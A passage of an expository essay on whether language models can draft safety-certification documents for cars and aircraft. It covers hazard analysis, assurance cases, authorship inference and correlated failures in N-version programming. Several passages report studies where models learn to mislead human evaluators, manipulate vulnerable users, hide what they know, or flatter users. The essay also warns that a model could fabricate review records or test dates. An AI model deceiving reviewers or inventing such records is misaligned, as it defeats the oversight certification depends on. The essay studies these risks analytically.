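$T$ covers only requirements that the model split correctly, and $F$ covers only templates that it chose correctly. A score of 0.83 therefore does not mean that 83% of the requirements were right. GPT-5.4 did much better than the two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These are its best scores with each kind of help:

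| Added to the prompt | Error handling | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Passages from the standard | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| A domain model (a structured description of the standard's concepts and their relations) | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Eight worked examples | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The domain model improved on plain passages by only 2.8% and 1.5%, which Darif and colleagues consider too little to justify building and maintaining one. Examples helped far more with the communication requirements. They probably taught the model the group's preferred wording as well as the task, because the scoring program was strict enough to mark "error" as wrong if the reference had "detected error". In that sense the examples contained a little information about what the markers wanted, as an assessor's published expectations do. The prompt also told the model to act as an expert requirements engineer,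 but included no information about who had written the requirements or who would review them.

Checking trace links requires even less information about people. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a system by Niu and colleagues that checked links between stakeholder and system requirements in automotive projects with 98.87% accuracy. Such systems recover links after the work is done, so they can establish that an item matches a requirement, which is mostly what a certifier needs, but not that the item's author had that requirement in mind when writing it.

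Some researchers give models developers' conversations to read. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a task in which models must link the goals of the Rust programming language project to related discussions in its developers' chat forum and explain each link. Human assessors judge the links and explanations. The task shows a model what named people want and disagree about, but DO-178C's trace data do not include links to conversations.

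### Hazard analysis and predictions about drivers

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do the hazard analysis that sets the ASIL. The test uses 3,000 hazard cases that certified safety engineers produced in industrial projects, all concerning one fault, unintended drive force. The researchers removed the names of vehicles, projects and suppliers. Two safety engineers then reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. This kind of analysis therefore apparently does not depend on knowing which company built the car.

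Nine models, including GPT-5.5, received situations that specified the road, weather, speeds, other road users and whether a driver was present. In most configurations, they identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They did badly at describing how the fault would lead to an accident in the given situation, often because they left out details such as a slope or the distance to the car ahead. The best score on this task was 0.20 out of 1.

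The models also rated risk poorly. Wu and colleagues measured the ratings with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. GPT-5.5 had the best score for the ASIL, 0.261. Asking models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. Across all nine models, they wrongly rated 41.0% of ASIL A to C hazards as needing only ordinary quality management, up from 14.9% without this step.

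Much of the difficulty came from rating controllability, which depends on what drivers will do. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.216. A simple rule that checked only whether a driver was present and whether the other road user was too close scored 0.145, higher than 13 of the 18 combinations. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts gave this case the second-easiest controllability rating, which led to ASIL B, while the model gave it the hardest, which led to ASIL D. At a constant 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to cover that distance, so a driver has some time to react.

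The models therefore struggled most clearly where ISO 26262 calls for a prediction about people, despite having been trained on huge amounts of human writing. But the prediction is about drivers in general, so information about P1, P2 or their managers would not have helped. Data on reaction times might have helped, and a domain-restricted system could use such data too. GPT-5.5 and the other models are no longer the strongest available, so a company could probably get better ratings today.

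*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model for a narrower task. The model reads a car's code and catalogues of the car's signals, and turns the code into a sequence of events. A conventional program then checks the sequence against rules, such as that the car must not accelerate after it detects a pedestrian. Each of the three test scenarios contains a deliberate fault: the car accelerates towards the pedestrian, relies on a laser sensor it doesn't have, or brakes before it has detected anyone. Three planted faults are too few to estimate how often the method would miss a real one. The design still suits a domain-restricted system well, because the inputs describe signals and code and the final check uses fixed rules.

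### Agents with job titles

*Aegis* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts to give agents the roles of people in a development organization. The agents all run on the language model Qwen-Max and write safety requirements and test plans for automatic emergency braking. The simplest version has a functional safety manager and a verification engineer. The second adds a functional safety expert, whose prompt describes it as more professional than the manager. The third also looks up documents and criticizes its own drafts.

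Each version scored higher than the one before, both with GPT-4o as the judge and with experienced safety managers who did not know which system had written what. These comparisons are fairly weak, because the managers scored more than five results from each version of Aegis but only one from GPT-4o working alone, and when GPT-4o was the judge, it compared its own work with that of Aegis.

The gain from the expert also doesn't show that the job title mattered, because the expert added a step in which it criticized and revised the manager's draft. A second pass with a checklist by an agent named "Agent 3" might have helped just as much. To test the effect of the titles, Shi and colleagues would have had to change only the titles and keep every instruction and step the same. Darif and colleagues left the same question open because all of their prompts started with the same persona.

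On the evidence so far, the roles in Aegis only divided the prompts and added a review. They make up a role record, since they specify which agent does which task. They do not include an authority record in the sense of ISO 26262, because the agents work in sequence and none controls another's budget or can block a release. The researchers combined the safety manager and the safety engineer into one agent to reduce communication, which they could do because no standard governs how software agents divide their work. The expert has a separate title but is not an independent reviewer, because it runs on the same model as the agent it reviews and may share its errors.

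The verification engineer's prompt requires a table of test cases with a column for the date each test took place, and it forbids leaving out any column. This matters for compliance because the agent plans tests but does not run them. A true date must come from whoever carries out the test, and a model instructed to complete the table might make one up.

### Records of who did what

Of the systems in these studies, the one that kept the most complete records about people used conventional automation instead of a language model. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ferreira Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025) describes work with an aerospace subcontractor to produce DO-178C documents throughout a project instead of at the end. Whenever a developer proposes a change to the shared code, a program collects the changed files, updates the trace tables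 and sends new requirements to the requirements database. A second program assembles a certification package at the end of each work cycle.

The trace tables record who was responsible for each item and when, which goes beyond what DO-178C requires of trace data. The programs take this information from the project's version control and task management tools as the work happens, so they don't have to understand or predict anything about the developers. If P2 approves version 8, the record can show P2's account and the time, but not whether P2 read the code. People still write the requirements and code and carry out the reviews. So far, the programs produce the software requirements document and the configuration index. Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues developed and checked their tools with industry professionals and describe the resulting package as "potentially certifiable".

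Existing software is a harder case. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, lacks the standardized documentation that DO-178C calls for. In *Automating Linux Kernel Documentation for Safety-Critical Compliance through Large Language Models*, Stanley, Stensland and colleagues (2025) had four families of language models write documentation for ftrace, a tool that records what the kernel is doing. Mistral's Devstral produced the documents that were most accurate and closest to the standard. The researchers present this as a starting point and ask what expert review process a certification authority might accept.

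A language model can read old code and describe what it does, but cannot tell from the code whether a second person reviewed it years ago. If nobody did, the company has to arrange a new review and record its actual date.

Authorship is also easier to record when a document is written than to work out later. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that people may find it hard to tell human-written safety arguments from model-written ones, particularly in very large projects. An identity record might therefore wrongly list P1 as a document's author without anyone noticing, and the independence check would then compare the wrong labels.

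### Assurance cases and NASA's criticism

Assurance cases seem well suited to language models because they are text with a fixed structure. Odu and colleagues expressed reusable assurance case patterns as logical rules and had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o fill them in for particular systems. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) summarizes the results as relatively good, but not good enough to certify a critical system without human intervention.

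Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA engineers, were more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they found 14 works on the subject, of which only eight tested whether the method worked. Some of these tests asked a model about the notation for safety arguments, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or objections that people had already written. The examples were small, came from academic papers and were older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating them. They concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that generalizes to full safety arguments in any field.

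Graydon and Lehman also doubt that a human check solves the problem, because supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument and nobody knows how well people do it. Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn in *Culture Clashes* that engineers may rely too much on such tools or reject them without good reason. Graydon and Lehman think the hard part of certification is thinking, so automating some of the typing may save little. They want researchers to compare models with cheaper kinds of help, such as giving human authors a set of argument patterns or a checklist of common objections.

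This criticism applies to some of the later studies more than others. SAFARI used thousands of cases from real projects, which addresses the complaint about small academic examples, and its poor risk ratings support the NASA engineers' caution. The avionics requirements are more open to the objection because Darif's group had already published them along with the reference answers.

Graydon and Lehman argue more generally that a language model's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning text produced without regard for the truth. This seems too strong for all such output, since engineers can test code and check a trace link against the two items it connects, regardless of what produced the code or the link. The term fits review records much better, because a model can write an equally fluent record of a review that never took place.

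Other researchers have used models to judge arguments instead of writing them. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) gave four models assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. Each prompt contained the text of the case, an explanation of the notation and one of four review criteria, such as whether the argument has structural errors or whether somebody could defeat it. The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (unusable) and listed problems and possible fixes. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful. The paper concludes that human reviewers are still necessary.

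The reviews were scored for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Those qualities matter to an author who wants to improve a draft, but an assessor would also want to know what share of the real flaws a model finds. The models needed no information about the author or the certification authority to give this kind of feedback.

### A small model of two reviewers

Human judgements of safety arguments are unstable. Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 171 objections that a language model had raised against two safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had separately rated, from 0 to 2, how well each objection stated what was wrong, where and why.

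The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The experts agreed on the reasons given for the cruise control objections in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Because each gave the top mark about 70% of the time, they would have agreed in about 57% of cases by chance. Kappa was therefore about $-0.02$, which is no better than chance. The highest of the six kappa values was 0.442.

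Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the ratings the experts agreed on, so that it could rate new objections automatically. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, though some of that may be due to how often the experts gave the top mark. The researchers present the program as a more objective check. It can also be described as a narrow human model that predicts what two particular people would approve of. Building it took fewer than 200 rated objections.

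Using the program to filter out vague objections seems fairly harmless. But a company could train the same kind of program on P2's past verdicts and, without changing the method, use it to pick the version of SA-3 most likely to pass.

### What the systems received about people

| Study | Information about people received | Information about people produced | What humans supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
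| Darif and colleagues | A job persona | None | Requirements and reference answers |
| *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* | Developers' discussions | Links to those discussions, with explanations | Judgements of the links |
| Wu and colleagues | Road users and whether a driver was present | People at risk and controllability ratings | Reference analyses |
| Petrovic and colleagues | None | None | Code and system descriptions |
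| Shi and colleagues | Job roles and their tasks | None, apart from a column for test dates | Prompt advice and scores |
| Ferreira Ribeiro and colleagues | Who changed each item, and when | Records of who did what | Requirements, code and reviews |
| Stanley and colleagues | None mentioned | None mentioned | Expert checking, still an open question |
| Yu and colleagues | None about the author or authority | None | Assurance cases and the final review |
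| Rohlinger and colleagues | Two experts' ratings | Predicted ratings | The ratings |

In most of these studies, the system received at most a role record about the people doing the engineering. This suggests that a model can draft technical documents without an authority record, a competence record or a model of particular colleagues. The evidence is weaker for compliance as a whole, because most of the documents describe the product. No study had a model write a plan for I3 independence, decide whether P2 was competent to review three-sensor logic, or assemble a full set of review records. No certification authority judged the results of any study.

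Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a framework for medical devices that suggests how to divide such work between a model and a reviewer. The model drafts a possible hazard and links it to its sources, and a qualified person fills in the decision and justification. The researchers plan to compare this arrangement with simpler prompting on unpublished cases, counting unsupported claims and timing the experts' reviews. The comparison would answer several of NASA's objections, but it would not show what difference information about people makes, because all versions of the system would receive the same information.

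### An experiment that would test the question directly

A direct test would keep the project and the language model the same and vary only the information about people. A company could take a finished project that has never been public, such as one for a brake controller, and set aside its safety plan and review records. The model would then write them again under six conditions:

| Condition | Information about people |
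|---|---|
| 1 | Placeholders only |
| 2 | Identity labels |
| 3 | Labels and roles |
| 4 | The same, plus reporting lines, budgets and release authority |
| 5 | The same, plus training and experience |
| 6 | The same, plus the reviewers' past verdicts and comments |

Assessors who did not know which condition produced each document would count missing content and compare every statement about people with the original records. Under the first condition, they would accept a blank where P2's findings belong and mark an invented review as an error. If the documents stopped improving at condition 5, compliance would not require the reviewers' histories.

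The sixth condition would also test whether a human model weakens the review. The researchers would have the model write up safety analyses containing known flaws, and count how many the reviewers accepted with and without their past verdicts in the prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

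flawed analyses in each group, which would take many reviewers. A rise from 10% to 60%, as in the earlier invented example, would show up with only about ten per group, so a small pilot could reveal a large effect. Researchers who wanted to know whether a domain-restricted system could do the work would have to repeat the first five conditions with a model that had learned only from technical material.

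## What technical work reveals about its authors, organizations and reviewers

A company can remove names and roles from everything it gives an AI system, but the remaining requirements, code and comments are still the work of particular people. The system might learn about one person from the way they write code, or about another from the drafts they accept. Studies of this problem support three claims that people often merge: that the data contain information about people, that a model can extract this information if somebody asks or trains it to, and that a model uses the information while doing engineering work. The third claim matters most for the software and its review.

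### Conway's law

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. Suppose one part of a brake controller reads the wheel sensors, a second calculates the braking force and a third drives the valves. If the first part sends wheel speeds to the second, their designers must have agreed on details such as the units. The designers of the first and third parts had nothing to negotiate if those parts exchange nothing. Replacing each part in a diagram of the system with the group that designed it therefore produces a diagram of the organization.

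Conway also argues that a manager constrains the design by dividing up the work, because the groups cannot effectively pursue a design that needs communication paths they don't have. In one of Conway's examples, a company assigned five people to one compiler and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Working backwards from the design to the organization is harder. Conway points out that one group may design several parts, which then become a single node in the organization's diagram. Three parts can be divided among groups in five ways, and ten parts in 115,975 ways, all of which fit Conway's argument. A system would need evidence beyond the design to tell which parts came from the same group.

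Later researchers looked for the same pattern in practice and called it mirroring. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies. Of the descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the hypothesis, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. Among descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, mostly software, 56% did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin also stress that the hypothesis predicts a match between organization and design but does not specify which shapes the other.

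### Comparing open-source and commercial products

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared products that do the same job, some built by many scattered open-source volunteers and others by commercial firms or small dedicated teams. Firms rarely share their source code, so some of the commercial products were ones whose owners had later released the code.

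The researchers measured how far a change in one file could spread. Let $V_{ij}$ be 1 if file $i$ depends on file $j$, directly or through other files, and 0 otherwise. Each file also counts as depending on itself. For a product with $N$ files,

$$\text{propagation cost} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} V_{ij}.$$

In their six-file example, A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could therefore affect F itself, E, C and A. Across all six files, a change to one could affect the other in 15 of the 36 possible pairs, counting each file paired with itself, so the propagation cost is 42%.

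| Product type | Open-source project | Commercial firm or small team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

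The open-source product was more modular in every pair. This suggests that the type of organization can help predict how modular a design is, although the cause is uncertain. Volunteers who rarely meet may create fewer connections between files, designers may choose a modular structure to attract volunteers, or volunteers may join projects that are already modular.

The table also allows a rough inference from a product's design to how its developers were organized. Any cutoff between 11.3% and 22.6% sorts eleven of the twelve products correctly. The exception is Gnumeric, where one person made almost 40% of the changes and four people made about 70%, according to its change log. In the open-source Apache web server, the top four made less than 25%. Gnumeric's design was therefore a better guide to how its developers worked than its "open source" label.

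But this cutoff comes from the same twelve products it sorts, and it separates only two very different kinds of organization. Most companies that make brake controllers would fall on the commercial side. Nothing in the comparison suggests that a model could work out from the braking software that P1 and P2 both report to M1, which it would need to know for ISO 26262's I2 grade.

AI agents may weaken the link between designs and human organizations, though this is still a hypothesis. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes testing whether delegation and shared context among agents help explain software's structure after accounting for human communication. If they do, a design may reveal as much about how a company arranged its agents as about its staff.

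### Predicting faults in Windows Vista

Information about an organization can also help predict where software will fail. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied 3,404 compiled program files from Windows Vista, totaling more than 50 million lines of code. For each file, they calculated eight organizational measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left Microsoft, and the lowest level of the organization chart at which one manager's staff had made most of the edits.

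They trained a statistical model on two thirds of the files and used it to predict which of the rest were prone to failure in the first six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. In their comparison with other methods, 86.2% of the files that the organizational model flagged were failure-prone, and it found 84.0% of all failure-prone files. A model based on how much the code had changed scored 78.6% and 79.9% on these two measures. One based on test coverage came close on the first, at 83.8%, but found only 54.4% of the failure-prone files.

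This study supports inferring faults from information about the organization. The measures came from personnel records and the history of edits, so the results do not show that anyone could reconstruct Microsoft's reporting lines from the code. They also do not show that reorganizing a team would prevent faults, since more engineers may work on a file because it is difficult. But they do give companies a practical reason to supply a system with more information about themselves than compliance requires. A manager deciding where to spend extra testing time might want a fault prediction based on who has left the company, although no objective in DO-178C requires one.

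Later studies give less reason to expect such measures to work everywhere. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer and Joblin, 2021) examined 25 large open-source projects and found no statistical relationship between bugs and how well developers' communication matched the technical dependencies in their work. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) repeated three earlier code ownership studies on nine projects at Brightsquid, a healthcare communications company, and found no strong link between the number of developers who had modified a file and its number of bugs. Neither study repeated the Vista analysis exactly, so the Vista result may still hold for very large companies with deep hierarchies.

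Project records can also be misleading. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis et al., 2025) repeated three studies of developers and software with each of four tools that extract data from project histories. The main conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but those of the third depended on the tool. One source of uncertainty is whether two accounts belong to the same person, so a system that reconstructs an identity record from a project's history could give one person two labels.

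### Recognizing programmers from their code

Code contains more information about individual authors than about their managers. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a model on changes to the Linux kernel to judge whether two changes had the same author. Their full dataset contained 398,505 changes by 4,474 people. They removed email addresses, sign-offs and review tags from the commit messages, and replaced numbers in the code with placeholders. No one in the test set appeared in the training set.

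The researchers measured how often the model rated a random pair of changes by one author as more similar than a random pair by different authors. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.907 from code alone, 0.931 from the messages alone and 0.932 from both. Some of the model's score may reflect subject matter instead of style, because developers tend to keep working on the same parts of the kernel. They tried to control for this during training but describe their controls as imperfect.

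General language models can make similar judgements without special training. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from 2024 could tell if two programs had the same author. The best result was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another test, a model received one sample from each of 500 C++ programmers and narrowed down the candidates in tournament-style rounds. It identified the right author 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Current models can probably do better.

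These results concern extraction, because the researchers either trained a model to compare authors or asked it to. The models also recover mostly information about identity. They can detect that the same person probably wrote two files, which partly undoes the anonymity of the labels P1 and P2, but this alone does not show what P1 believes or would approve of.

The author of safety-critical code may be harder to identify. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models on samples from 463 developers. Samples shorter than about 200 tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) gave the models too little information, and the models confused developers who had solved a problem in the same way. The altitude comparison is only a few lines long, and a project's coding standard would make P1's code look more like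 everyone else's.

The effect of similar coding styles is hard to measure, however. Dipongkor and colleagues report 64% accuracy for C++ and 94% for C# in one dataset, and attribute the gap to less variation in style among the C++ samples. But the C# samples came from only four authors, compared with 142 for C++, which would make the C# authors easier to identify even if style varied equally in both languages.

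If a language model writes the code, the code's style may point to the model instead of P1. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports methods that can identify which language model generated a piece of C code. A human reviewer's comments would still be in the reviewer's own style.

Recognizing authors could help with compliance by catching wrong labels in an identity record. Ravich and Fire tested a detector by putting the wrong author's name on 10% of their test changes. Using only the code, it caught 62.7% of the mislabeled changes with the false alarm rate limited to 1%. In a project with 1,000 changes and ten wrong labels, a detector with the same accuracy would correctly flag about six and raise about ten false alarms. A quality engineer could investigate sixteen changes, but a flag would not prove that a record is false.

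### Inferring who somebody is

Ordinary text reveals much more about a person than a line of code does. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They summarized each user's posts, including stated and inferred facts about demographics, career and interests, and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. From these summaries, a language model with web search correctly identified 226 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right.

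Each attempt cost between \$1 and \$4. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were easier to find than most anonymous users because they had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. The agent also had access to the web, which a system that writes safety documents may not need. Still, their method suggests that problem reports and review comments could identify P2 even if P2's name is removed, especially if P2 mentions a previous employer or an unusual specialism. Combined with a web search, such comments could reveal part of a competence record that the company never meant to supply.

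Models can also represent facts about a person internally without stating them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could read a chat model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal activity. The chat model was based on Llama 2. Changing these estimates changed the model's answers, so the model was using them in conversation.

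When asked, a model may not reveal what it has inferred. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, in one case the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Their work shows that models can behave this way, not that they commonly do. A company therefore can't establish that a system has no model of P2 just by asking it.

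Neither study involved engineering work. A company could test more directly whether a system uses knowledge of an author by giving it L-7 twice, once with examples of P1's earlier code and once with equivalent examples from P4. Some differences in layout or variable names would be harmless imitation. But if the system, when shown one author's code, consistently left out a check that author tends to miss, its knowledge of the author would have affected the engineering.

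### Training on human approval

The best evidence that models learn to exploit reviewers comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to prefer. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and compared these judgements with the known answers.

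Training made the models better at convincing people, but not at doing the tasks correctly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions and 18 for programs. Some programs were harder to read and passed the tests the evaluators wrote, but still contained errors.

This result is directly relevant to compliance work because one of the tasks was programming. The models may have learned weaknesses that most hurried people share, such as checking only a few simple inputs, so the result doesn't show that they represented any particular reviewer. P2 would have more time and might run an independent set of tests, so the effect might not be the same size in a safety review.

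Later work found that models can learn to treat different people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

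Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and the tasks were not safety reviews. The result still matters for how a company tests such a system, because an average over all reviewers could look good even if the system wrote sound analyses for most reviewers and persuasive but flawed ones for P2. The company would have to compare what each reviewer accepted with the flaws that later tests or reviews found.

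A milder version of the problem appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

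### Filtering the training data

A company could try to stop a model from learning about people. The closest large test concerns dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove such material. The models lacked much of the knowledge and were slow to regain it during further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

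Information about people would be much harder to filter out than a specialized part of biology. A filter can look for documents about dangerous viruses, but human preferences and habits appear in almost everything people write, including manuals and code comments. Removing psychology textbooks and social media would probably make a model worse at predicting P2's reactions. The model would also lose some of the ordinary knowledge that helps it notice that "within 1,000 feet" is ambiguous.

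Training a system only on code would not hide the code's authors either. Ravich and Fire also tested a much simpler program that compared short sequences of characters and had no earlier training on human writing. Using only code, it scored 0.834, compared with 0.907 for their best model. A system restricted to one domain could therefore still learn to tell P1's code from P4's, although it would have less general knowledge for predicting what either of them wants.

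The company could remove more clues to who wrote the code from the copy that the system reads. When Dipongkor and colleagues altered code to mislead their models, deleting comments and deleting unused code were among the most effective changes. Removing comments is easy, but the system then loses the explanations that P1 wrote for other engineers. Restructuring the code to disguise its author is riskier, because the system might then analyse code that differs from the version aboard the aircraft.

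Filtering the training data also doesn't control what the system learns from material it reads later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. By the same logic, a system trained without information about people could still learn P2's habits from P2's past reviews, so the company would also have to restrict access to those reviews.

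## Experiments on whether separate reviewers make separate errors

The independence rules are based on the assumption that a second party will catch much of what the first missed. If both tend to overlook the same faults, separating them achieves less than that assumption implies, however little they know about each other. Researchers have tested the assumption on people since the 1980s and more recently on AI systems.

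### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. The method works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

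The programs were good. Six never failed, and on average a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If two versions fail independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both fail on a given input is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 \times p_2.$$

One version from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about twice in a million inputs, but they did so 325 times. Across all 27 versions, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected under independence, and eight versions failed on two of those inputs.

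About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Students working separately made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem hard.

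### What a second reviewer adds

The same arithmetic applies to reviews. Suppose that a batch of code has 1,000 faults and that P2 and P4 each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss about 10 of the same faults, or 1%. But if half of each one's misses come from a misunderstanding they share, both miss the same 50 faults. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, and if those misses are independent, about three overlap. Both then miss about 53 of the same faults.

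| Reviewers | Faults left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| P2 alone | 100 |
| P2 and P4, independent misses | 10 |
| P2 and P4, half of each one's misses shared | 53 |

The second review still removes almost half of the remaining faults, but a third reviewer with the same misunderstanding would remove only two or three more. In general, let $\theta$ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault. If two equally able reviewers work separately and miss a share $p$ of faults on average,

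$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. An identity record can show that P2 and P4 are different people, but it contains no information about this variance.

Knight and Leveson studied programmers, and reviewers might behave differently. Shimeall and Leveson later found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures, which gives some reason to expect similar results for reviewers. Testers may well make the same mistakes as programmers.

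### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". They said the testing was inadequate and that their own experiments, which used a stricter method, had different results.

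In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. The critics had counted identical faults, but voting depends on whether versions fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA group that included Kelly ran such a test on 20 programs it had developed by a method similar to the critics', and it also rejected independence.

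The reply seems convincing on this point, although the original experiment used one problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson also concluded only that people should not calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, and they accepted that the technique may still help.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that tests cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently when failure rates must be as low as aircraft need. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours. Checking that figure directly would take even longer than testing one program to a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

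The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes *technical independence* from managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the checkers must form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they should test it further to make sure it doesn't hide errors. ISO 26262's I3 grade requires independence in management, resources and release authority, but has no equivalent condition on tools.

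### The experiment repeated with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

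Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same coding tool (65%) and still did so in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). Voting nevertheless reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

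Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. If program $i$ fails $F_i$ of $T$ tests and program $j$ fails $F_j$, the number they should both fail by chance is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}.$$

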